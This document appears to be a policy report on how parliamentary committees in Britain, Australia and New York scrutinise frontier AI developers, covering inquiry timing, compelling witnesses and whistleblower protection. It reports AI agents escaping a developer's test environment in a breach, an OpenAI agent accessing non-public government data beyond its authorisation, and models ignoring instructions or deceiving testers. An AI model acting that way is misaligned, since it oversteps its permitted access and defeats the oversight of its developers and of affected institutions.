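One way to judge these speeds is by how much AI models improved in the meantime. That improvement can be measured by task length, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. The best-known measurements come from METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the models attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's task length is the point where the curve crosses 50%.

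By this measure GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a task length of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. That is a 200-fold increase in 35 months, or a doubling roughly every four and a half months. AISI and Anthropic both put the recent doubling time at about four months. (AISI's estimate uses an 80% success rate.)

If models' task length doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power of *m*/*T* over *m* months. The Australian government answered the Senate committee 736 days, or about 24 months, after the committee's appointment. With a four-month doubling, task length would double six times in that period, growing by a factor of 64. In the Commons committee's 36 days, it would go through about 0.3 of a doubling, growing by a factor of about 1.2. The last column uses METR's older, slower estimate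 of a doubling about every seven months, which covers 2019 to 2025.

| Interval | Length | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee, appointment to final report | 8 months | 4-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Senate committee, final report to government response | 16 months | 16-fold | 5-fold |
| Senate committee, appointment to response | 736 days | 64-fold | 11-fold |
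| Australian joint committee, appointment to letter | 53 days | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Commons business committee, hearing to report | 36 days | 1.2-fold | 1.1-fold |

Most of the delay came after the Senate committee had finished its work. The Senate asks governments to respond within three months, so ministers were more than a year late. If they had met the deadline, the process would have taken 11 months, enough time for less than a sevenfold increase at the faster rate. The committee could have saved a few months at most by reporting faster.

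The size of the increase depends heavily on the doubling time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR calculated a doubling time of only 89 days since 2024. At that rate, the increase would be about 300-fold rather than 64-fold. METR has since corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

The measure has also become unreliable for the best models. METR warns that it cannot reliably measure task lengths above 16 hours with its current tasks. Few of the tasks take a person that long, so the result for a very capable model depends on those few and on the shape of the fitted curve. METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and could say only that its task length was at least 16 hours. The two fastest inquiries took place after that evaluation, so their rows in the table rely on the assumption that an earlier trend continued.

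A committee can use this calculation to judge how far to trust old evidence about what models can do. It is a poor measure of danger, because a 64-fold increase in task length does not make a model 64 times as harmful. It also does not apply to legal findings. A finding that no regulator can stop a release, for example, remains true until parliament changes the law.

### What the faster inquiries gave up

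The slowest of the five inquiries, which produced the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), heard from the widest range of people. The committee received more than 70 written submissions, held ten oral evidence sessions with witnesses including campaigners, lawyers, technology companies and regulators, and had a law professor as special adviser. It heard about the profiling of prisoners and about employers who used AI to flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. People affected in these ways rarely have lobbyists in Westminster, so a committee that takes evidence only by invitation could easily miss them.

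The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard three panels on the first day of its inquiry: former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then four large developers, then AISI and senior officials. It chose not to issue a general call for written evidence at the start. It could do without one partly because it had held hearings on AI since the spring. The transcript of the final hearing in the Business and Trade Committee's earlier inquiry, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), lists seven members present, six of whom were still on the committee in November. A new committee that tried to report in 36 days would have had much less to draw on.

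Speed also seems to have made the Commons report less thorough. It covers ten gaps in Britain's safeguards in about 14 pages. It gives about one page to the lack of a power to halt a dangerous model, probably the most contentious of the ten. A page is enough to show that the power is missing, but not to work out who should use it, on what evidence and with what right of appeal.

Australia's joint committee covered 13 areas in about three months, and some of its proposals are only outlines. It wants licences for large data centres but, as the law firm Piper Alderman points out, did not say who would need one, who would issue it or how it would fit with planning approval. The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* says the committee recommended no concrete way to share the economic gains from AI. The academy had a reason to find the report lacking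 in detail, because it was promoting its own answer, a 2.5% levy on the revenue of AI companies and data centre operators. However, Piper Alderman found similar gaps and had no such proposal to promote.

Speed is less clearly to blame for disagreement among committee members. The joint committee had three months, and Senator David Pocock wrote a dissent of nearly 300 paragraphs to its final report. The Senate committee had eight months, and its members also disagreed. The Australian Government response lists Coalition commentary on all 13 recommendations in its final report and additional comments from the Greens and Pocock. The members probably disagreed about how far to regulate companies, and more hearings seldom settle that.

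### Which findings lasted

The claims in the oldest report in the table have had the most time to turn out wrong. In February 2024, the Communications and Digital Committee said in *UK will miss AI goldrush unless Government adopts a more positive vision* that "apocalyptic concerns" about AI were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee thought the government had focused too much on a narrow view of AI safety and should do more to promote the technology's benefits.

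That order of priorities now looks wrong. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AISI believed, without being certain, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In the Hugging Face breach, agents had already escaped a developer's test environment. None of this proves the peers wrong about human extinction, since the breach was very far from a catastrophe. They also said catastrophic risks could not be ruled out and that there were no agreed warning signs. But they treated loss of control as a matter that could wait, and within three years it was the Prime Minister's main subject.

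Their call for mandatory safety tests on high-risk models stayed relevant for much longer. Ministers did not introduce the tests, and nearly three years later the Commons business committee was still complaining that developers did not have to provide independently scrutinised safety evidence before a release.

Some conclusions in the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's 2024 report also stayed relevant longer than others. *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* endorsed the policy of leaving AI to existing regulators, provided that ministers were ready to legislate if gaps appeared. By late 2026, two other committees had concluded that Britain needed a new regulator. The science committee was also worried that developers had not given AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, access to some models before release. This was still a problem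 in 2026 because access remained voluntary.

The human rights committee took so long to report that its evidence was old by publication. Its call for written evidence had closed a year earlier, in September 2025, according to a UK Parliament transcript. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. A new Prime Minister took office as the inquiry ended, and the minister for AI changed departments. The committee acknowledged that many high-profile developments had come after it finished taking evidence and that no report could keep pace.

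Even so, the report's main conclusions still held, because they were about the law. Britain still had no single body coordinating AI regulation, and developers could still pass liability to the businesses that used their systems. The report also covered the risk that AI systems would ignore or override instructions. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* cites OpenAI's July 2026 incident as evidence of this risk.

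The Australian government's response to the Senate committee went out of date faster than most of these reports. In April 2026, ministers wrote that established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI's risks and that the new AI Safety Institute would not be a regulator. Seven months later, the same government proposed a regulator separate from the institute.

It is too early to judge the fast reports in the same way. The Commons report was 12 days old when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee on 30 November. By then, a cyberattack had forced Britain's welfare department to take some services offline, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. According to 10 Downing Street, he also set out four aims for an international agreement on AI. These aims covered part of what the committee had asked ministers to publish within three months. A fair comparison would assess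 each report at the same age, perhaps one and two years after publication.

The evidence so far suggests that how long a finding stays accurate depends more on its subject than on the speed of the inquiry. Judgements about what models could do, or which risks deserved attention first, were out of date within about two years. Findings about who had access, who was liable and who could stop a release held until the rules changed. A committee could therefore take longer over institutional questions, as long as it publishes its technical findings quickly or rechecks them first.

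### Terms of office and elections

A committee can report in five weeks and still have a short time horizon because its members serve limited terms. A Lords committee member who signs a report in the second year of a three-year term will have left by the time the committee reviews it two years later. The reviewers then have to work out from the files why their predecessors believed a witness or dropped a proposal.

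Suppose a nine-member panel has three-year terms and replaces three members each year. Immediately after each change, three members are new, three have served one year and three have served two. With six-year terms and three replacements every two years, three would be new, three would have served two years and three would have served four, apart from unexpected departures. The longer terms are better for following a developer's promises over time, but worse for independence and up-to-date technical knowledge.

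Long terms for members and short appointments for technical advisers would help inquiries keep up with AI development. Lord Hennessy, a historian of British government, said in the Liaison Committee's *Review of Investigative and Scrutiny Committees* (2018) that committees usually turn to late-career academics and do not find the best young researchers soon enough. Because AI models change every few months, someone who has just finished a doctorate may be the better adviser on test results, while an older colleague may be better on how institutions fail.

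Elections interrupt committees however long their members' terms are. The Commons science committee published an interim report on AI in August 2023 and its final report in May 2024, just before Parliament dissolved for a general election, so it had to address its recommendations to whoever formed the next government. In Australia, the May 2025 election fell between the Senate committee's report and the government's response. That may explain some of the delay, though ministers still took 11 months after the election to respond.

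When the House of Commons dissolves, its committees stop work and their inquiries lapse. The business committee calls its AI inquiry "long-term", but Britain must hold an election by August 2029, so the inquiry has less than three years unless the next committee continues it. Staff and files can remain in place after an election, as can a statutory panel whose members are not legislators.

Elections also affect what members want to examine. An MP gets little credit for preventing a problem that would have appeared ten years later under another government, as is familiar from pensions and climate change. This difficulty may be less severe for frontier AI, because the problems are arriving sooner. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the prospect of AI building better models without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". For a committee that oversees developers, looking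 ahead may mostly mean starting on a subject a year or two before newspapers cover it.

### Finland's Committee for the Future

The best-known parliamentary committee on long-term issues is Finland's Committee for the Future, which parliament created as a temporary body in 1993 and made permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are all MPs. Once in each four-year electoral term, the government sends parliament a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee drafts parliament's reply. It also assesses how new technologies may affect society and advises other committees when they ask. It handles hardly any bills, so it can choose most of its own subjects.

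The committee hears experts, commissions studies and compares scenarios for the next ten or twenty years. In 2013 it published an assessment of 100 emerging technologies and how they might affect Finnish society. It published a new version five years later, so readers could see which forecasts had changed.

There is little evidence that the committee changes policy. *Encouraging a longer time horizon* (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2020) describes a committee that mostly avoids party conflict but has little direct influence on legislation. This is probably because it has no bills to vote on or hold up, which makes it easier for members to agree on long-term questions and for ministers to ignore them. Legislatures in Chile, Lithuania and Uruguay have set up similar committees, but this is stronger evidence that the idea is appealing than that it affects policy.

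For AI, the most useful part of the Finnish model is the government's obligation to write down its view of the future. Officials who plan for AI already make assumptions about how quickly it will improve, and a review body could examine those assumptions if ministers had to publish them. Publishing every four years would be too infrequent, since a four-month doubling time allows 12 doublings in that period. An annual statement of a few pages, covering the next five years, would be more practical.

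A small body could also assign one staff member to spot subjects that might become important while they are still barely visible, as Hennessy suggested for the Lords' permanent committees. He also warned, in effect, against a committee that only thinks, saying that the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy had excellent members but met once a month and seldom reported.

### Combining early advice with a long inquiry

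Hennessy wanted Lords committees to have "a mixed portfolio of the long, deep studies and the quicker ones". A single inquiry can combine both if it publishes in stages.

Australia's joint committee did this with its October letter. According to Xinhua, the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies and giving security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. It kept both recommendations in its final report about six weeks later, adding that the experts should have "employee-like access" and suggesting that companies training their models abroad could meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. It also proposed limits on how regulators could use the information that companies had to report.

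The letter therefore gave ministers useful advice early, and the members did not have to retract it. But they sent it about nine days before the AI researcher Toby Walsh gave evidence. A committee that has already advised a prime minister may find it embarrassing to change its mind. It can reduce this problem by limiting early advice to the points it is surest of and listing the open questions.

Committees can spread their work over a longer period by publishing a series of reports. The Commons science committee listed 12 challenges of AI governance in its 2023 interim report and returned to them in a second report in 2024. Between the two, at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, developers agreed to let the government test new models, so the committee could use its second report to ask whether they had done so. The business committee also plans a series. It described its November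 report as the first, and on the same day asked for evidence on a possible global convention on AI safety.

An interim report does not help much if the government waits for the final one before replying. Australian ministers answered the Senate committee's interim and final reports together, about 18 months after the committee made its first set of recommendations.

Fixed review dates are less common. The human rights committee wrote only that it "may revisit this area in future", which does not commit it to a review. A firm date would oblige the members, or their successors, to look again even if AI were no longer in the news. The committee should also be able to reopen a finding sooner if something important changes. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the business committee proposed regulation under which material changes in an AI system would trigger a new safety assessment.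 The same principle could apply to a committee's findings about that system.

The following clauses combine these methods. The time limits are placeholders.

> Within 60 days of opening an inquiry, the committee decides whether to send early advice. This advice covers only steps that the evidence already supports and that ministers could later reverse, and it lists the questions on which the committee is still taking evidence. The committee publishes each part of its findings when that part is ready, and the government replies to each part within two months. Every finding has a review date, which is within six months for findings about what models can do and within two years for findings about laws and institutions. The committee reconsiders a finding within 30 days if an incident casts doubt on it, if a developer starts using a much more capable model than those the committee examined, or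 if a witness corrects important evidence. Before an election, the committee publishes a list of its unfinished work and review dates, and its staff keep the evidence for the next committee.

Clause 1 would have allowed the Australian committee to recommend a review of the protections on government data, since an unnecessary review does little harm, but a permanent licensing scheme would have had to wait. Clause 2 works only if parliament's own rules require the government to reply, and even then ministers may reply late, as they did in Australia.

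The six-month limit in clause 3 is based on how fast task length doubles. At four months per doubling, task length grows almost threefold in six months and eightfold in a year. If progress slowed to the seven-month rate, members could move the reviews further apart. If nothing relevant has changed by the time of a review, the committee need only publish a sentence confirming the finding and a new date.

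Clause 4 could overwhelm a small staff in a year like 2026. The 14-person body costed earlier reserves 400 working days a year for unexpected incidents. If reconsidering a finding takes 60 days of staff time, that is enough to reconsider six. The seven-person version reserves 200 days, so it could reconsider three, leaving only 20 days for new incidents. Its members would have to choose which findings to reconsider, and they should probably start with any that ministers are about to use in a bill.

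## Taking evidence from developers, former staff and officials

Even a well-timed inquiry needs people who know the answers to attend and give them. Most parliamentary committees can "send for persons, papers and records", meaning they can order people to attend and hand over documents. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gets its powers from the standing orders of the House of Commons. The Joint Committee on Human Rights can require documents and written evidence and examine witnesses. In describing its powers, neither committee mentions a penalty for refusing.

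### When a witness refuses

Committees nearly always start by inviting a witness. If the witness declines, members can issue a formal summons, which an officer of the House delivers. If the witness still refuses, the committee can report this to the whole House, which may declare the witness in contempt (guilty of obstructing its work). The Commons last fined anyone in 1666 and last imprisoned anyone in 1880. It is doubtful that it could do either now, but in practice it can issue a reprimand.

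A reprimand can matter little. In 2018 Dominic Cummings, who had directed the main campaign to leave the European Union, refused to give evidence to the culture committee's inquiry into disinformation, even after the House ordered him to. The House formally admonished him in April 2019, and less than four months later he was the Prime Minister's chief adviser.

People with a business to protect are easier to persuade to give evidence. Rupert Murdoch, an American citizen, at first declined to answer MPs' questions about phone hacking at his newspapers, but he appeared in July 2011 after the committee summoned him. Such pressure probably works on most frontier AI developers, since they want British customers and government contracts.

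In 2022 the Commons Privileges Committee recommended making it a crime to ignore a summons without a reasonable excuse, with the courts deciding guilt. That would need an Act of Parliament and would do little about witnesses abroad, because a British summons has no force outside the country. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there, so a committee can summon people who work there, but not their superiors in San Francisco, who make most of the decisions it would want to ask about.

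| Legislature | Penalty for ignoring a summons | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| UK House of Commons | In practice, a reprimand | The House, by vote |
| Australian Parliament | Up to six months in prison, or a fine of up to A$5,000 for a person and A$25,000 for a company | The chamber concerned, by vote |
| US Congress | Up to a year in prison and a fine | The chamber votes, then federal prosecutors decide whether to bring charges |
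| New York City Council | Whatever a court orders | A court, at the council's request |

The Australian fine would not deter a frontier developer. According to Information Age, OpenAI said in autumn 2026 that it was spending more than US$500,000 (A$717,000) a day reviewing its agents' past behaviour. The maximum fine for a company would pay for about 50 minutes of that work.

The US Congress is much better placed to compel evidence, because most of the large developers are American and defying a subpoena (a legally binding order to testify or produce documents) can lead to prison. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, two former advisers to President Trump, each served four months in 2024 for doing so. But prosecutors declined to charge Mark Meadows, Trump's former chief of staff, over the same inquiry, so the power depends partly on whether the government of the day will prosecute.

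New York's city council held a hearing on AI risk on 5 October 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to attend only after the council threatened to subpoena them, according to a CNBC story carried in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena, and the council's speaker, Julie Menin, said she would go to court. Enforcing the subpoena may take months of litigation.

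Witnesses in New York also testified under oath. British committees can require an oath, which makes lying perjury, but they seldom do. An oath deters false answers but does much less to prevent vague ones. Menin asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google to promise not to release a model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reports no such promise from any of them. OpenAI's witness, Morgan Dwyer, replied that the company would not release models it did not consider safe. That reply leaves OpenAI with the decision Menin was asking it to give up, although it sounds like agreement.

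### Workarounds for companies based abroad

In 2018 the Commons culture committee repeatedly invited Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, to answer questions about disinformation and the misuse of users' data, but he sent subordinates instead. The committee's chair, Damian Collins, announced that it would summon Zuckerberg the next time he entered Britain. Collins then invited other parliaments to join in, so that Zuckerberg would have to refuse all of them at once.

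Mark Zuckerberg refused all of the legislators' requests to testify. When legislators from nine countries met in London on 27 November 2018 as the International Grand Committee, they questioned Richard Allan, a Facebook vice-president and member of the House of Lords, beside an empty chair for Zuckerberg. The group met in Ottawa in May 2019, where the Canadian hosts had subpoenaed Zuckerberg and his deputy, Sheryl Sandberg. Neither came, and the Canadian committee voted to summon them the next time they entered the country.

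Zuckerberg appeared before the US Congress and the European Parliament in the spring of 2018, so he was willing to face legislators who could do his company serious harm. The Grand Committee generated publicity and some shared expertise, but including more parliaments gave it no more power to compel him to appear.

Collins had more success with documents. Six4Three, a small American company, was suing Facebook in California and had obtained many of Facebook's internal emails through the lawsuit, but the court had sealed them. When Six4Three's founder, Ted Kramer, visited London in November 2018, Collins sent an officer of the House to his hotel with an order to produce the papers. After Kramer missed the deadline, officials escorted him to Parliament and warned him that he could face a fine or prison. He handed the papers over, and the committee published about 250 pages in December. They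 showed, among other things, that Facebook had given some favoured companies access to data about users' friends after restricting it for others.

The committee got documents that no hearing would have produced, but only by luck. The man who supplied them risked punishment in California for complying and probably overestimated what the Commons could do to him. Facebook complained that the documents came from an opponent's lawsuit and lacked context. A committee that obtains papers this way should offer the company a chance to supply the missing ones before it publishes.

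AI developers have also refused to give evidence. Screen Daily reported that in early 2025 Google and OpenAI declined to attend a joint session of the Commons science and culture committees on copyright, saying that a government consultation on the subject was still open. This was a poor reason, since a company can tell MPs what it is about to tell ministers. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the science committee, gave both companies three weeks to answer four written questions, including whether they would publish their responses to the consultation. She said the committee wanted to see the responses even if they weren't published, and asked the companies to send someone to any future session. If a company declines a hearing, an immediate letter with a deadline is probably the best a committee can do, and it at least puts the refusal on the record.

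Public bodies can be slow too. In his letter *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that a meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had then offered a date during the party conference recess, when MPs would be away. Byrne copied the letter to the AI minister. A minister can tell officials to attend, so this problem is much easier to fix than a refusal by a developer in California.

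### The Commons hearing of 13 October

Byrne's committee wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta on 22 September 2026, inviting them to a hearing. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* described the invitations as a summons. The committee gave the companies a week to say whether they would come and asked for written answers before the hearing. The Argentine news site Infobae reports that the committee asked ten questions, which covered compulsory safety tests, AISI's access to models and training data, and whether executives who approve a release should be personally liable for it.

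Asking the companies in writing first made sense. If the company panel had lasted an hour, each of the committee's 11 members would have had about five and a half minutes to question four companies, and hearing ten answers from each company would have allowed 90 seconds per answer. Because the companies had already given their basic positions in writing, members could use the panel to ask about whatever the answers left out.

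The order of witnesses was also sensible. Four former employees spoke first, so MPs could put their allegations to the companies. The officials came last, so MPs could ask them whether the government could check what the companies had just promised. But all the panels were held on one day, so nobody had time to check an answer before the next panel, and the former employees had no chance to respond to the companies. A week's gap between the companies and the officials would have helped with both problems.

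The companies disagreed about binding rules. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said that rules should be mandatory. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI was more cautious but wanted some mandatory elements, starting with incident reporting. He thought voluntary commitments were a bad long-term plan for the most advanced models. When asked directly whether he supported a mandatory legal framework, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind replied that the company's priority was to work on standards. Rob Sherman of Meta welcomed Britain's existing regulators for particular sectors.

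These answers are more informative together than separately. Two of the four companies have asked for some binding rules, which makes it harder to believe that such rules are unworkable. Ministers might have concluded that they were if all four had opposed them. But a company may support a rule because it would burden its competitors more, so MPs should ask each supporter which rule it would find hardest to follow.

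The officials gave the most direct evidence. De Zoete acknowledged that AISI could not stop a company from releasing a model, even one that AISI considered dangerous, and said that AISI did not certify, approve or reject models. Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, agreed that the whole regime was voluntary for the moment. This was already known, but ministers can dispute a committee's reading of a document more easily than a plain admission by the official in charge.

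Officials give evidence on behalf of ministers, so they can describe a gap in the law but will not usually call for new legislation. They also rarely volunteer documents. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that when Andy Burnham passed on an AISI warning to the Commons Liaison Committee in late November, he read out only selected passages of the letter containing it. An obvious next step for any committee would be to ask for the whole letter.

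### OpenAI and Anthropic in Sydney

A week before the Commons hearing, Australia's joint committee questioned OpenAI about its agent's access to the Medicare statistics portal. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, flew in from the United States. Information Age reports that OpenAI had by then confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. Kwon conceded that the company's response had not been good enough and that it should have told the affected organisations much sooner. He said it had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, but had since learned that a warning with partial information was better. He also said OpenAI would welcome compulsory reporting of incidents.

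The explanation for the delay may be the most useful part of this evidence, because a law that requires companies to report an incident once they have established the facts would have allowed the same delay. The deadline should instead run from when a company first suspects an incident. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company would notify Australian authorities within days, which gives lawmakers a starting point for deciding how long the deadline should be.

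Darcie Newland, who works on gender-based violence at the Working with Women Alliance, wrote in The Point, a site run by the Australia Institute think tank, that committee members had given AI companies "free rein to advertise". Her larger complaint was that the committee had not asked about sexualised fake images, synthetic child abuse material or discrimination by AI systems, which are harming people now.

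The charge of advertising seems only partly fair. Both companies had argued in their written submissions that changes to copyright law would encourage them to invest in Australia, and Kwon advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites, even though an agent from Kwon's own company had got into one. But advertising does not normally include an admission that the company failed to warn a government about a breach. Her point about subjects is stronger, although the committee also heard from unions, creative workers and academics over four days of hearings. The committee spent its short time with the companies on the breach, but it could have put her questions to them in writing.

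### Checking a technical claim

Members cannot judge most technical answers as they hear them, but they can ask which document an answer is based on and have an adviser read it. Here are four claims from the October hearings in London and Sydney, with the documents that would support or undermine them.

| Claim | Document to ask for | What an adviser would check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough" | The test report and the pass mark | Whether OpenAI set the pass mark before it saw the results, and whether its staff still use the model |
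| Anthropic has looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none | A description of the search | Which logs it covered, and whether it would have found OpenAI's Medicare incident |
| OpenAI spends a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power on alignment (making models do what people intend) | Monthly figures and the definition behind them | Whether the total includes the clean-up after the summer's incidents |
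| OpenAI and Anthropic would act on evidence that a model is unsafe | Emergency plans, and contracts with companies that host their models | Which copies they can switch off, and how quickly |

Duff Gordon told MPs that OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra was evidence that the company takes safety seriously, according to LBC. That may be true, but a company can still use a model internally after cancelling its release, and an unreleased research model was the main driver of the Hugging Face breach. One follow-up question could have established whether GPT-6.1 Astra was still running.

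Anthropic's claim depends on how good its search was. Suppose the search covered 60% of the relevant logs and would have detected 80% of the incidents in them. It would then have had a 48% chance (0.6 × 0.8) of finding any given incident, so if there had been only one, the search would more likely than not have missed it. These percentages are invented. The real ones could be far better, and the committee could have asked for them.

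Putting the same question to every company makes evasions easier to see. In September 2025 the Commons Treasury Committee sent six technology companies 12 questions each about AI in financial services, according to Pinsent Masons. Hillier (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, told Anthropic that the committee would publish both the letter and the reply. Readers can compare the published answers side by side. At a hearing, by contrast, companies that speak later have already heard the earlier answers.

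A review body can also compare what a company says at different hearings. In New York, Google's witness supported a "comprehensive" federal framework for AI. Eight days later in London, her colleague at Google DeepMind would not say that he supported a mandatory one. The two positions may be compatible, since a federal framework could consist largely of voluntary standards or serve mainly to override state laws. If their staff had watched the New York hearing, MPs could have asked which of these Google meant.

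Committees can also usefully compare companies' answers over several years. In 2023 the chair of the Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked Meta and Microsoft whether they could recall a model that turned out to be unsafe. Enikos.gr's *Εάν ένα μοντέλο ΑΙ γίνει επικίνδυνο, μπορείτε να το κλείσετε;* reports that Meta's witness said it depended on the technology and how people used it, and that Microsoft's did not answer. Both witnesses, Rob Sherman of Meta and Owen Larter of Microsoft, appeared before the Commons committee three years later, Larter by then for Google DeepMind. This time MPs got a clearer answer from OpenAI and Anthropic. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that the two companies promised to act if AISI or the intelligence agencies brought them convincing evidence of danger, but admitted that they do not always control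 models that other companies host. A committee's staff should keep a list of unanswered questions by company and by witness, and bring it to each hearing.

A committee can also put the same question to a developer and to the body that tests its models. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's most powerful model, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. That reply did not address whether Anthropic had withheld its model. A committee could ask AISI and each developer separately for a list of models, with the dates on which AISI requested and got access to each one, and compare the lists. MPs have wanted similar information since 2024, when the Commons science committee called on the next government to name any developers that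 had refused access before release, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*.

### Evidence in private

Companies will not hand over some of these documents if the committee is going to publish them, and in some cases they are right to refuse, such as with a list of weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Westminster committees can hear witnesses in private and publish an edited transcript, or no transcript at all. Private conversations are already a large part of their work. In the year to November 2025, the Business and Trade Committee heard from more than 250 witnesses in public and 750 people in private.

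Most of those 750 people probably attended roundtables and would not have minded much if their views had become public. A developer's security records are more sensitive, and ordinary select committee members do not have security clearance. Cleared staff could read the records and describe their findings to members in general terms, or the committee could pass classified material to the Intelligence and Security Committee, which is allowed to see it.

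A company may also want privacy only to avoid embarrassment, so the committee should ask it to explain what harm would come from publishing each passage it wants to keep confidential. Members then decide what to withhold, and publish a short description of that material and their reasons for withholding it. Private evidence can also improve a public hearing. For example, once an adviser has read the test report, a member can ask in public whether the company set its pass mark before the test, without revealing anything dangerous.

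### Former staff and the price of speaking

Former employees can tell a committee which documents exist and which questions the company hopes to avoid. They can also be wrong, out of date or angry. Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic, told the New York hearing that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. That was his opinion, and other informed people disagree. His account of what he saw people do at Anthropic is evidence that a committee can check against documents. Members should spend most of their time with former staff asking what those staff witnessed.

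Witnesses at Westminster have strong but limited legal protection. The Bill of Rights of 1689 prevents courts from questioning proceedings in Parliament, so a company cannot successfully sue in Britain over what someone told a committee. An Act of 1892 makes it an offence to punish a person for giving evidence to a committee. But the protection covers only evidence that the committee has formally accepted, and a witness who repeats the same claim to a journalist may lose it. It also does not apply abroad, which matters when the witness's employer, contract and shares are American.

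The threat of losing shares can be the most effective way to keep former staff quiet. When William Saunders, a safety researcher, left OpenAI in 2024, he signed an agreement not to disparage the company so that he could keep the right to sell his shares. TIME's *Two Former OpenAI Employees On the Need for Whistleblower Protections* reports that he thought an interview might cost him millions of dollars. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and believed he was giving up a similar amount. After press coverage, OpenAI said it would not take back shares from people who criticised it. Kokotajlo testified in New York in 2026.

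Some researchers at Google DeepMind in London have contracts that forbid them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. British law voids any such term where it would stop a "protected disclosure", according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. For a disclosure to be protected, the worker must reasonably believe that it is in the public interest and tends to show certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger, such as a crime or a threat to health and safety. Google told staff on 30 October 2026 that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave. It removed the lifetime part for new employees but did not change existing contracts. One employee doubted the clause was enforceable but expected it to frighten people anyway.

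Whistleblowing laws also tend to be written for cases where somebody has broken a rule. Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* reports that current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind objected to this in a June 2024 letter, because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. The objection is weaker in Britain, where the law covers dangers to health and safety even if they are legal, but an engineer who saw a model deceive its testers would still have to guess whether a tribunal would consider that a danger.

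None of this protects a person's job very well. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety, two of whom had helped to investigate the Hugging Face breach. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three called the reasons a pretext and said OpenAI was punishing them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that the company had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI denied the allegations and said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but a committee could ask OpenAI to show it the policy and the alleged breaches in private. Whoever is right, colleagues who know about the breach have seen two of its investigators lose their jobs, and the dismissed staff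 said the dismissals were already having a chilling effect.

A committee can reduce the risks of speaking to it in a few easy ways. It can summon a former employee who is willing to talk, which gives them a better defence against a claim of breach of contract because they were ordered to appear. It can accept evidence without publishing the witness's name, provided that its staff know who the witness is and have checked the claims. When it invites each company to give evidence, it can also ask for written confirmation that the company will not enforce any confidentiality or non-disparagement term against people who give evidence, and then publish the replies. A company might reasonably make an exception for trade secrets, but the public would be able to see if it refused altogether.

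### Grandstanding and the guest list

Hearings also give politicians a chance to perform. Ju Yeon Park, a political scientist, measured this in *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), using transcripts of 12,820 hearings of US House committees between 1997 and 2016. Crowd workers judged how far a sample of members' statements sent a political message rather than sought information, and Park trained a program on their judgements to score the rest. Members grandstanded more when they had less power over legislation, for example when they were in the minority while one party controlled the government. In a later study, she found that members who grandstanded more later won a larger share of the vote.

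Both findings are discouraging for a review body, which has no legislative power and, if it is parliamentary, has members who want votes. They may not fully apply in Westminster, where voters mostly choose between parties and a member gains less from performing well personally. Still, Byrne told Wired that the October hearing was meant to expose the companies' differences and show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted, according to Infobae. His motives don't make the answers less valid, and the officials' admissions do support him. But a chair who announces what a hearing was supposed to prove gives the companies an excuse to dismiss it, and members who already know the conclusion are less likely to ask questions that might contradict it.

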